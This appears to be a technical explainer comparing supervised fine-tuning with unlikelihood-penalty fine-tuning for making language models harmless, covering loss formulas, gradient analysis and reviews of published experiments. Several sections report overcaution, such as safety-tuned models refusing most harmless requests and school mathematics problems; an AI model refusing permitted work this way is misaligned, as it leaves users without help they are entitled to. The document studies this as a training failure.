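# Contrastive fine-tuning with unlikelihood penalties, compared with supervised fine-tuning for harmlessness

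## What supervised fine-tuning does for harmlessness, and what it leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further on examples of good responses. To make a model harmless, developers pair dangerous or abusive requests with refusals or safe answers, and training raises the probability of those responses. Contrastive fine-tuning, as defined here, also uses examples of bad responses and adds a penalty to the training objective that lowers their probability. This is usually the unlikelihood penalty, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves. Its advocates expect it to suppress harmful answers better than SFT does, including those that closely resemble good ones.

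### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the part of the response written so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. A sampling program picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

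$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt and y a response of T tokens.

Suppose a user asks how to store cleaning products, and the good response is "Store bleach and ammonia separately" (mixing them produces toxic gas). If each word is one token, and the model gives each of the first four words a probability of 0.5 and the last one 0.3, the whole response has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.019. Long responses have very low probabilities even when each token is likely. For example, a response of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.00003.

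Training works by pushing down a number, the loss. For SFT the loss is minus the logarithm of the good response's probability, which is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as it approaches zero. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss splits into one term per token:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss for the bleach response starts at about 4.0. If training raises the probability of each of the five words to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.5 and the probability of the whole response rises to 0.59.

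### What counts as harmless, and how researchers measure it

The simplest way to respond harmlessly to a harmful request is to refuse, but a model can also give a safe and useful answer. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards such answers where possible, including partial answers that leave out the actionable details. Much of the research on SFT for safety still uses refusals as its examples of good responses, which affects both the resulting models and the tests.

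One common measure is a harmfulness score from a second model trained to predict human ratings. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, trained such a scorer on conversations in which hired workers tried to get harmful responses from a model and then rated the result from 0 (nothing harmful) to 4. Because this training data contained only hostile questions, the scorer also rated answers to ordinary instructions as harmful. Adding 2,000 ordinary examples fixed this without changing the safety trends. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, follow the same evaluation practice but give the scale as 0 to 5, so a score is hard to interpret outside its own paper.

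The other common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully under a given test. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot". It counts the same phrases in replies to harmless requests to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The rule is easy to apply, but it counts safe, useful answers and gibberish as successful attacks if they lack a stock phrase. Miscounting gibberish matters for penalty methods, which can leave a model unable to write meaningful text. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates are between different quantities. Differences within one paper, on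 one test, are more trustworthy than differences between papers.

### Safety-Tuned LLaMAs

An experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, though old for this field, shows clearly how SFT for harmlessness works. They drew 2,000 hostile questions from a public dataset and had GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite them as instructions, so that "How do I break into a house?" became a request for a step-by-step guide. GPT-3.5-turbo also wrote safe responses, most of them refusals, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. They then mixed 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 of these examples into 20,000 general-purpose instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a Falcon model with 7 billion.

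Without the safety examples, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness scores began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. Adding these examples hardly changed the model's general ability. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, it scored 77.16 with no safety examples and 77.09 with 2,000, and its scores on the other benchmarks showed no pattern of decline either.

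Over-refusal limited how many safety examples could usefully be added. Bianchi and colleagues also tried 50 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", and the model trained with 2,000 safety examples mishandled more than half of them. Models trained on hostile *questions* also complied with hostile *instructions* more often than models trained on instructions did. This fits the general complaint in *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) that the results of SFT depend on what the dataset covers. Bianchi and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks on the model's safeguards, and they expected expert attackers to get through.

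Newer results show the same pattern, with larger effects. Xue and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 without the usual safeguards, which answered 80 to 86% of harmful requests on three benchmarks, and fine-tuned it on refusals together with about 22,000 ordinary instructions. The attack success rate fell to between 0 and 1.4%, but refusals of harmless requests rose to between 57 and 99.9%, depending on the benchmark, and the model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. They attribute this to the model learning to associate refusal with innocent parts of the harmful prompts, such as "Can you help me". They then replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless ones, made by stripping the harm out of the harmful training prompts. Refusals of the mathematics problems fell to 1%, while the attack success rate rose only to between 2 and 8%. This considerably reduced unnecessary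 refusals without using any bad responses, although the model still refused more than 50% of requests on two of the five harmless benchmarks.

Lu and colleagues note that SFT needs much less data and time than reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model trains against a learned model that scores its responses. SFT is also stable, because its loss cannot go below zero and falls only as the model learns to reproduce the good responses, so training does not reward driving any probability to an extreme that the data do not support. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) compared SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of good and bad responses and widens the gap between their probabilities. On a small model with 350 million parameters, 42% of responses to harmful prompts counted as harmless before training, 48% after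 SFT and 36% after DPO. The test used only 50 prompts, so the gain from SFT amounts to three responses, and DPO ran for half as many passes through the data. This is weak evidence for ranking the two methods, but it does show that adding bad responses to the training data does not guarantee a more harmless model.

### The gap

The SFT loss has no term for bad responses, so any fall in their probability is a side effect of raising the probability of something else. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, points out that a model can satisfy this loss without learning to tell the right answer from a tempting wrong one.

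Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals can, as a side effect, make blatantly harmful answers much less likely. A refusal and a compliant answer usually differ from the first word, such as "Sorry" or "Sure". Probabilities at each position must add up to one, so raising the probability of "Sorry" lowers the total probability of the alternatives. If "Sure" drops from 0.6 to 0.01, every response that begins with it becomes sixty times less likely, including harmful responses that nobody thought to collect. But the loss does not include the probability of the rest of the harmful text *given that the response has already begun with "Sure"*, which changes only because the model uses the same weights in many contexts. Xue and colleagues also study a variant of SFT that addresses this directly by placing a short compliant opening before the refusal in the training examples.

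Bad answers that resemble good ones are harder. Go back to the cleaning products and take the bad response "Store bleach and ammonia together". It shares four of its five words with the good one. Suppose "together" also starts at 0.3, and that SFT on the good response raises the four shared words from 0.5 to 0.9 while "together" falls to 0.05. The probabilities of the two responses then move like this:

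| | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| "Store bleach and ammonia separately" | 0.019 | 0.59 |
| "Store bleach and ammonia together" | 0.019 | 0.033 |

Training made the dangerous response more likely than before, because it raised the probability of that response's first four words along with those of the good one. But the dangerous response's odds relative to the good one fell from even to one in eighteen. Which change matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks once will almost always get the good answer, but someone who samples a thousand responses will see more bad ones than before. The numbers are invented, and real models may behave better or worse, but the SFT loss does not rule out this outcome.

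### Adding the penalty

The contrastive remedy is to put the bad response into the loss. In words, the combined loss is the SFT loss on the good response plus a weight times a penalty on the bad one. Writing g for the good response and b for the bad one:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(g_t \mid x, g_{<t}) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{t} \log\bigl(1 - p(b_t \mid x, b_{<t})\bigr)$$

The penalty on a single token is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. It is small when p is low and rises steeply as p approaches one, from about 0.01 at p = 0.01 to 0.7 at p = 0.5 and 2.3 at p = 0.9. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the SFT term. Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025) use almost exactly this formula for safety training, with λ = 0.4, in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*. Part of their argument is that developers usually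 discard toxic responses, although these are easy to obtain and show a model directly what to avoid.

A penalty alone specifies which answer to avoid but not where the probability should go instead, while SFT, as *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) notes, directly supervises what the model should produce. The penalty and SFT terms can also conflict. In the bleach example, a penalty on every word of the bad response would lower the probability of "Store bleach and ammonia" while the SFT term raises it. Xu and colleagues avoid this for a shared opening by starting the penalty at the first token where the two responses differ, but the penalty still applies to words the responses share later.

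Papers differ in where they apply the penalty. Lu and colleagues apply it to the probability of the whole bad response rather than of each token. They combine it with SFT on ordinary instructions, so the training data has no safe answers to the harmful prompts. Penalizing the whole response can make the penalty far smaller. For the earlier hundred-token response, where each token has probability 0.9, the token-level penalties add up to about 230. The whole-response penalty, taking the formula literally, is about 0.00003, because the product of the token probabilities is already tiny.

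### What the name refers to

No paper appears to use the name "contrastive fine-tuning" for exactly this sum of an SFT loss and an unlikelihood penalty. The closest name is "Contrastive Unlikelihood Training", from *Reasons to Reject?* (2023), but that method first compares a response's token probabilities under two conditions to find the inappropriate tokens, then penalizes those. *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) combines SFT on correct reasoning with the unlikelihood loss on failed attempts and calls the result "unlikelihood fine-tuning", which is probably the best existing label. Xu and colleagues use the term "fine-grained dual instruction tuning". The looser use of "contrastive" has a precedent in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022), which treats unlikelihood training as another name for contrastive learning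 in text generation.

Other papers use "contrastive" for losses that behave quite differently. Chodavarapu's "Compositional Contrastive Fine-Tuning" adds two terms to SFT, one requiring the correct answer to outscore each wrong one by a margin and one ranking the answers against each other. Both terms depend only on the difference in scores, so a wrong answer can become more likely as long as the right one's score rises faster. *TermGPT* (2025) makes a question more similar to its correct answer and less similar to the incorrect options. *Back to Basics* (2024) uses "contrastive-style loss" for the SFT loss on the good response minus the same loss on the bad one. The subtracted term amounts to gradient ascent on bad responses and has no lower bound, so the loss keeps falling as the bad response's probability drops from one in a million to one in a billion, whereas the unlikelihood penalty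 is practically zero by then.

From here on, contrastive fine-tuning means supervised fine-tuning (SFT) plus a term that lowers the probability of specified bad responses. That term is the unlikelihood penalty unless the text names another.

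## The original unlikelihood experiments on repetition and dialogue

Unlikelihood training was first developed to reduce repetition. The language models of 2019 wrote fluent sentences but often repeated themselves, especially under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. One model, continuing a sentence about the languages in a song, soon wrote only the word "Portuguese" again and again.

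*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2019) attributes repetition to the likelihood objective, which is the SFT loss applied to ordinary text. This loss rewards a model for getting the whole distribution over next tokens roughly right, but greedy decoding uses only the most probable token. A model can therefore have a low loss and still rank a repeated word just above the right one. The loss also trains the model only to continue human text. When the model continues its own text, small errors accumulate, and nothing in training corrects them.

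The researchers found signs of excessive repetition even when their baseline model predicted only the next word in human-written text. The model's top guess had already appeared among the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words people actually wrote.

### Negative candidates

Their remedy was to name, at each position in a text, a set of tokens that the model should make less likely. They called these tokens negative candidates. The loss at position t is then

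$$L_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; - \; \lambda \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

where x_t is the correct next token, C_t is the set of negative candidates and λ is the penalty weight.

In token-level training, the negative candidates are all the earlier tokens in the passage except the correct next one. If the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", training raises the probability of "mat" and lowers that of "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". Because the correct next token is excluded, the penalty doesn't apply to repetitions that a human writer chose. The candidates require almost no computation and no labels.

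Token-level training still only shows the model human text, whereas sequence-level training penalizes repetition in the model's own output. The model takes the first 50 tokens of a passage and writes 100 more by greedy decoding. A program then finds phrases that repeat ones from earlier in the continuation, and each token in a repeated phrase becomes a negative candidate at its own position. Because generating continuations is slow, Welleck and colleagues used this method only for a short period of fine-tuning, in which about half the updates applied the sequence-level penalty and the rest used the loss from the model's earlier training.

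### Results on repetition

The main experiment used a 16-layer Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. Initial training took up to 150,000 updates, and sequence-level fine-tuning took 1,500. To measure repetition, Welleck and colleagues calculated the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicated another. They also reported perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts human text. A perplexity of 25 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words, so lower is better. Beam search, the other decoding method in the table, keeps several candidate texts in parallel and returns the most probable one.

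| Training | Repetition, greedy decoding | Repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | .442 | .523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | .283 | .336 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | .137 | .019 | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | .058 | .013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | .006 | | |

A 100-word continuation contains 97 four-word sequences. Under greedy decoding, about 43 of them were duplicates in the baseline's text, compared with fewer than six in the text of the model trained with both penalties. That model's perplexity was about one point higher. The sequence-level penalty reduced repetition more than the token-level one, with far fewer updates and no increase in perplexity, which suggests that bad examples work best when they come from the model's own output.

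The test closest to a comparison of SFT with contrastive fine-tuning started from GPT-2, a pretrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikitext-103 reduced its repetition only from .506 to .460, while fine-tuning with the sequence-level penalty reduced it to .042. The penalty worsened perplexity more clearly here, to 18.49 compared with 15.82 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Human judges broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Crowdworkers read two continuations of the same opening and picked the more natural one. They preferred the model with both penalties to the baseline in 41 of 50 comparisons (82%), the model with only the sequence-level penalty in 41 of 58 (71%), and the model with only the token-level penalty in 17 of 30 (57%). The last result could easily be chance.

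The evidence for the penalized model is weaker when it is compared with methods that change only the decoding. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable tokens, and beam blocking forbids repeated four-word sequences. Crowdworkers preferred the penalized model to nucleus sampling in 59% of comparisons and to beam blocking in 60%, but neither result was statistically significant. Other researchers in the field, who did not know which model had written what, preferred it in 83% and 74%, but they made only 70 comparisons in all. Nucleus sampling reduced the baseline's repetition to .015. Adding both penalties reduced it to .0007, well below the human rate of .006. The penalty has no target rate, so it can reduce repetition too much.

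### Whether the loss was the cause

Welleck and colleagues found that changing the likelihood objective reduced repetition, and inferred that the objective was a primary cause. But the change could have helped even if the cause lay elsewhere. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) called this explanation "superficial" and attributed the problem to repetition in the training data. They trained GPT-2 models on text with different amounts of repetition and found that models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitively. They then kept the ordinary likelihood loss but randomly hid repeated phrases in the preceding text from the model during training. On Wikitext-103, this cut the share of duplicate four-word sequences from 32.6% to 2.1%. Token-level unlikelihood training reduced it only to 22.9%, and hiding the same number of random tokens reduced it to 22.7%.

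This is a serious challenge to the causal claim, but less so to the method. Hiding the repeated phrases raised perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3, whereas token-level unlikelihood training left it unchanged. The comparison also omitted the stronger sequence-level penalty. The dispute is still open. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, found that models of similar size trained on the same text differ in whether they get stuck on a single token, a difference that the training data alone cannot explain.

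Repetition has also returned in models that write out long chains of reasoning. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found a good deal of it in these models but little in several instruction-tuned models. Under greedy decoding, one small reasoning model looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it had learned from. The researchers attribute this mainly to the small model's imperfect learning, which doesn't fit neatly as a fault in either the loss or the data.

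### Malicious and generic replies

A few months before the unlikelihood paper, He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, used bad examples to train a chatbot against unwanted content. They wrote a list of 500 malicious sentences, such as "i will kill you" and "you are stupid", and used a search algorithm to find inputs that would make the chatbot say them. A sentence counted as a hit if some input gave it about the same per-word probability as an ordinary reply. For each hit, they used gradient ascent on the loss, rather than the unlikelihood penalty, to lower the sentence's log-probability until it no longer qualified, and they mixed in ordinary training to preserve the chatbot's other abilities.

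The researchers also wrote 500 similar sentences and kept them out of training. For example, "i will kill you" was on the training list, and its held-out counterpart was "i 'm going to kill you". The table shows the share of sentences that were hits for chatbots trained on three sets of conversations. For the last column, the researchers added 2,000 machine-written paraphrases to the training list.

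| Training conversations | Listed sentences, before and after | Unlisted sentences, before and after | Unlisted, after training with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu technical support | 16.4% → 0% | 12.6% → 2% | 0% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 27.8% → 3.8% | 27.6% → 13.4% | 2.6% |
| Film subtitles | 40.7% → 5.8% | 36.6% → 12.2% | 6% |

The suppression spread to sentences outside the list, but unevenly. On the telephone data, half of the unlisted hits remained until paraphrases covered the gaps in the list. The unlisted sentences were also very similar to the listed ones, so the experiment shows that the method can suppress rewordings of a known insult, but it shows much less about new kinds of malice.

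The second target was generic replies. The chatbot trained on telephone calls gave the same answer, typically something like "i don't know", to 37.4% of inputs. He and Glass penalized any reply that had recently exceeded a set frequency, and the share of the most common reply fell to 9.8%, close to the 10.0% in the human conversations. Raters compared 300 pairs of replies and preferred the penalized chatbot in 36.4% of them and the original in 18.3%, with the rest tied. When the chatbot was trained on film subtitles, raters preferred the penalized version in only about eleven more pairs out of 300 than the original.

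In both experiments, the penalty also suppressed tokens needed for normal text. Malicious sentences consist largely of ordinary words, so penalizing whole sentences made words such as "you" and "are" less likely in harmless text too. In the experiment on generic replies, every bad example contained the marker that ends a sentence, and its probability fell so far that the chatbot rambled on ungrammatically. To fix this, He and Glass reduced the penalty on the end marker to a tenth. For malicious sentences, they exempted a handful of common tokens, so that in "i hate you" only "hate" was penalized. Even so, almost every word in the malicious sentences lost probability, when ideally only the offensive ones would. The problem persists in current work. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains models to avoid flawed reasoning, warns that penalizing ordinary grammatical words can damage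 a model's general ability to reason.

### Contradictions

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the unlikelihood penalty to dialogue in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They began with faults that a program can count. On a dataset of long answers to questions, penalizing repeated phrases reduced repetition within answers from .617 to .055, and raters preferred the results. In conversations based on Wikipedia, penalizing copying from the source text nearly halved the copying but raised repetition within replies from .014 to .037.

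The next experiments targeted contradictions, with a setup that closely matches contrastive fine-tuning for harmlessness. The data came from Dialogue NLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The model received ordinary likelihood training on about 310,000 pairs without a contradiction and the unlikelihood penalty on 110,000 contradictory ones. Every token of a contradictory reply was a negative candidate.

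Before this training, the model usually assigned contradictory replies a higher probability per word than neutral ones, probably because contradictions share so many words with the sentence they contradict. The neutral reply had the higher probability in only 18% of comparisons before training, and in 78% afterwards. The perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 12.5 to 248.9, a roughly twentyfold drop in the typical probability of each token. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

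One example shows that the model had learned more than a list of forbidden words. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had just said that they do not like running, but lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker had said that they do. This gives some support to the claim that penalties can separate bad answers from good ones that resemble them. The effect was weaker when a reply repeated the speaker's sentence almost exactly but changed 12 years to fifteen, with perplexity rising only from 3.1 to 17.6.

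The baseline was not trained on Dialogue NLI, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra good examples. On the sentence pairs, the penalty probably caused most of the improvement, because the perplexity of the good replies also rose, and the gap widened only because the perplexity of the contradictory replies rose more. In full conversations, which are closer to real use, the perplexity of neutral replies fell from 45.1 to 40.3, so the extra good examples may have helped there. The perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model still ranked the contradiction above a neutral reply 30% of the time. The tests also scored replies that the researchers supplied, so they did not measure how often the model contradicted itself in its own writing.

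### From repeated words to harmful responses

A few lines of code can find repeated phrases in a model's own output and mark the exact tokens at fault. This requires no human labels and provides as many examples as training needs. Harm is harder to detect automatically because it depends on the whole response and the request. For example, each word of "Store bleach and ammonia together" is harmless on its own, and no simple rule identifies the sentence as dangerous.

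A person or a classifier therefore has to judge which examples are bad. He and Glass wrote their bad examples by hand, and Li and colleagues used an existing labeled dataset. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, note that bad examples can be hard to construct for purposes such as reducing toxicity or bias, and that training may then need scores from an external classifier. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, train such a classifier on human labels and use it to mark the model's own responses as good or bad for another round of training. This gives the model new mistakes of its own to learn from, as sequence-level training did for repetition, but the model also learns the classifier's errors.

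Those errors can be large. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge the same requests and responses. The judges largely agreed on requests involving violence and similar overt harms, and none rated more than about 7% of them as safe. For requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, the share rated safe ranged from 13% to 81% across judges. One judge also rated most of the responses to these requests as unsafe, while the others did not. A penalty trained on one judge's labels would therefore suppress responses that another judge rates as safe.

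Even a correct label for a whole response doesn't show which tokens to penalize. Welleck and colleagues tested penalizing random tokens in the model's continuations instead of repeated ones. Penalizing 10% of the tokens reduced repetition under greedy decoding from .429 to .253, perhaps because many of the randomly chosen tokens were repeats. Penalizing 90% left repetition at .434 and halved the number of different words the model used, from 10,600 to 5,300.

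## What the gradients predict

The unlikelihood penalty acts on one token at a time, and its gradient gives the exact effect at a single position. This effect explains why penalizing one harmful opening can make another more likely, and why penalizing words shared by a good and a bad response limits how likely the good response can become.

### Scores, probabilities and gradients

At each position a language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns these scores, or logits, into probabilities:

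$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where z_i is the score of token i. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The gradient of the loss at a score is the rate at which the loss rises as that score rises. Training moves each score the opposite way, so a positive gradient means that the score falls. How far it falls depends on the step size, which developers choose. Differentiating the softmax gives

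$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - p_j)$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if i and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) uses this rule to derive the gradient of any loss that depends only on one target token's probability. The SFT term and the penalty are both losses of this kind, with different targets.

The SFT loss on the good token g is −log p_g. Its gradient with respect to that token's score is p_g − 1, which is negative, so training raises the score. For every other token i, the gradient is p_i, which is positive, so training lowers those scores, and it lowers the scores of the most likely tokens fastest.

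The penalty on the bad token b is −λ log(1 − p_b), where λ is the penalty weight. Its gradient is λp_b at the bad token and −λp_b p_i/(1 − p_b) at every other token. Adding the two terms gives the gradient of the combined loss at a position where both responses have the same preceding text:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_b} = (1+\lambda)\,p_b \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_g} = m\,p_g - 1 \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = m\,p_i \;\text{ for all others}$$

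$$m = 1 - \lambda\frac{p_b}{1-p_b}$$

Welleck and colleagues derived the same result, with α in place of λ. The bad token's score falls 1 + λ times as fast as under SFT alone. For tokens that are neither good nor bad, the penalty multiplies the SFT gradient by a factor m. When the bad token's probability, p_b, is low, m is close to one and the gradient is almost the same as under SFT. But m falls to zero when p_b reaches 1/(1 + λ). Above that, m is negative, so training raises the scores of tokens that SFT would lower.

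### Penalizing one bad opening

Suppose a user makes a harmful request. The good response begins with "I" ("I can't help with that") and the bad response with "Sure". The model might also begin with "Here" ("Here is how"), which is just as harmful but does not appear in the training data. With λ = 1 and a probability of .70 for "Sure", m is 1 − .70/.30, or about −1.33.

| First word | Probability | SFT gradient | Gradient with penalty |
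|---|---|---|---|
| "I" (opens the refusal) | .10 | −.90 | −1.13 |
| "Sure" (penalized) | .70 | .70 | 1.40 |
| "Here" (equally harmful) | .15 | .15 | −.20 |
| "No" | .05 | .05 | −.07 |

SFT lowers the score of "Here". With the penalty, training raises it.

The effect on probabilities is less obvious, because each one depends on all the scores. *F-GRPO* (2026) gives the rule for small steps:

$$\Delta p_i = p_i\Bigl(\Delta z_i - \sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j\Bigr)$$

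A token becomes more likely whenever the change in its score is greater than the probability-weighted average change across all tokens. "Here" can therefore gain probability even while its score falls, as long as the score for "Sure" falls faster. The next table shows the result of applying the gradients directly to the four scores and recalculating the gradients after each step. The step size is one, which is much larger than real training would use.

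| First word | Start | SFT, 1 step | With penalty, 1 step | SFT, 5 steps | With penalty, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | .10 | .32 | .43 | .83 | .87 |
| "Sure" | .70 | .45 | .24 | .087 | .038 |
| "Here" | .15 | .17 | .25 | .055 | .063 |
| "No" | .05 | .06 | .07 | .026 | .026 |

After one step with the penalty, the probability of "Here" has risen from .15 to .25, making it a more likely opening than "Sure". But the probability of "Sure" is now below .5, so m is positive, at .68, and the score of "Here" starts to fall. It falls more slowly than it would under SFT at the same probabilities, because m is less than one. After five steps, the combined probability of the two harmful openings is .10 with the penalty and .14 without it, although "Here" alone is slightly more likely with the penalty. Longer training would drive both openings toward zero under either method, so the difference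 matters most when training is short.

Penalizing "Here" as well doesn't lower its score at first, because the penalty on "Sure" pushes the score up by more than the penalty on "Here" and the SFT term push it down. The gradient at "Here" starts at −.05 and becomes positive once the probability of "Sure" falls below two thirds. A single penalty on the combined probability of the two words avoids this conflict and gives a gradient of .30 at "Here" from the start.

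The smaller the penalty weight, the more probable the bad token must be before the reversal begins. With λ = 0.4, the weight Xu and colleagues used for safety training, m is negative only when that probability exceeds .71.

None of these calculations accounts for what the words mean. Lu and colleagues criticize their own whole-response penalty for this, since it treats all alternatives to the harmful words alike, even if some mean the same thing. Their preferred loss uses the vectors that represent tokens in the model, and pushes the average vector of the predicted next token away from the harmful token's vector. If words with similar meanings have similar vectors, moving probability from "Sure" to a close synonym reduces this loss very little.

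*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) lists promoting irrelevant tokens as a property of unlikelihood training, and proposes a loss that does not change those tokens' scores. This property applies to the penalty term by itself, but in the combined loss, the scores of other tokens rise only while the bad token is above the threshold.

When λ is at most one, unlikelihood training always raises the good token's score by more than any other score at that position, so the token's probability rises too. In the example, the gradient at "I" is −1.13, so its score rises faster than under SFT. *Straight to the Gradient* (Lin, Han and Joty, 2021) argues that above the threshold, where the gradient is larger than one in size, training may make the good token less likely because that would shrink the gradient. This is a mistake, because gradient descent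 follows the direction of the gradient and does not minimize its size. The paper's experiments do show that the penalty makes the model less fluent, however. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 13.2 after ordinary training, 16.1 with the unlikelihood penalty and 14.2 with the paper's own method.

### Words that both responses share

Often the good and the bad response have the same token at the same position. The SFT term then contributes a gradient of p − 1 and the penalty contributes λp, so the total is

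$$(1+\lambda)\,p - 1$$

This is zero when p is 1/(1 + λ). Training makes the shared word more likely when p is below that value and less likely when p is above it. With λ = 1, it therefore drives each shared word toward a probability of one half.

In the bleach example, if the penalty covers every word and λ = 1, the four shared words settle at .5 each, so the good response's probability cannot exceed about .06, even if its last word, "separately", becomes certain. SFT alone raised it to .59. With λ = 0.4, the limit is .26. With λ = 1 and a shared opening of twenty words, the limit would be about one in a million.

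This is a problem for the claim that the penalty handles bad answers that resemble good ones. Xu and colleagues remove the limit on the shared opening by starting the penalty at the first word that differs. After that word, the preceding text differs, so the two terms no longer act on the same scores, though they still change the same model weights.

Tuan and Wang (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*. They compare unlikelihood training with DPO and with ExMATE, whose penalty is proportional to the bad response's length-adjusted probability. For each method, they separately analyze positions where the good and bad tokens differ and positions where they match, assuming that the model's predictions in the good and bad contexts are nearly equal.

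Where the good and bad responses have different tokens, all three methods raise the good token's score and lower the bad one's. DPO mainly shifts probability between the two and leaves other tokens' scores nearly unchanged. Unlikelihood training also changes the others, with the same turning point at 1/(1 + λ). Where the responses share a token, unlikelihood training raises its probability when it is low and lowers it when it is high. Tuan and Wang therefore recommend unlikelihood training when the two responses have few words in common and suppressing the bad one matters nearly as much as promoting the good one. Safety training often meets the second condition, but it doesn't meet the first when the bad response is a near miss that shares many words with the good one.

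They also predict that unlikelihood gradients can explode, and suggest this is one reason the method easily breaks a model's language. This seems wrong for the gradients on the scores. The fraction 1/(1 − p_b) grows without limit as the bad token approaches certainty, but it multiplies p_i, which cannot exceed 1 − p_b, so the penalty's push on any other token is never larger than λp_b. Part of their derivation also treats the sum of the token penalties as one penalty on the whole response, which can be a very different quantity. The conflict over shared and ordinary words seems a more likely cause of broken language.

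Tuan and Wang tested their predictions on two datasets. In CausalDialogue, a collection of conversations, the good and bad cases have the same response and differ only in the preceding conversation. Unlikelihood training of T5 models with 60 to 738 million parameters gave worse perplexity than SFT, as predicted, but widened the gap between the good and bad cases. That gap is hard to interpret because it is a difference between the raw probabilities of whole responses, and these differences were below 10⁻²⁶. On Anthropic's dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot responses, where the good and bad responses are worded differently, unlikelihood training behaved much like SFT.

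### Three ways to penalize

Gradient ascent on bad responses flips the sign of the SFT loss, so its gradient with respect to the bad token's score is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This gradient is close to zero when the bad token is nearly certain and approaches one as p falls to zero. The unlikelihood gradient has the same direction but is p/(1 − p) times as large, so it equals p for the bad token's score and shrinks as training makes the token less likely.

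A penalty on the whole response, −log(1 − P), where P is the response's probability, multiplies the gradient-ascent push at every token by P/(1 − P). The table shows the push on each bad token's score when λ = 1. For the whole-response penalties, the values are for a response of 50 equally probable tokens.

| Penalty | Push on each token | p = .9 | p = .5 | p = .01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token unlikelihood | p | .90 | .50 | .01 |
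| Gradient ascent | 1 − p | .10 | .50 | .99 |
| Whole response | (1 − p)P/(1 − P) | .0005 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Whole response, normalized for length | p/50 | .018 | .010 | .0002 |

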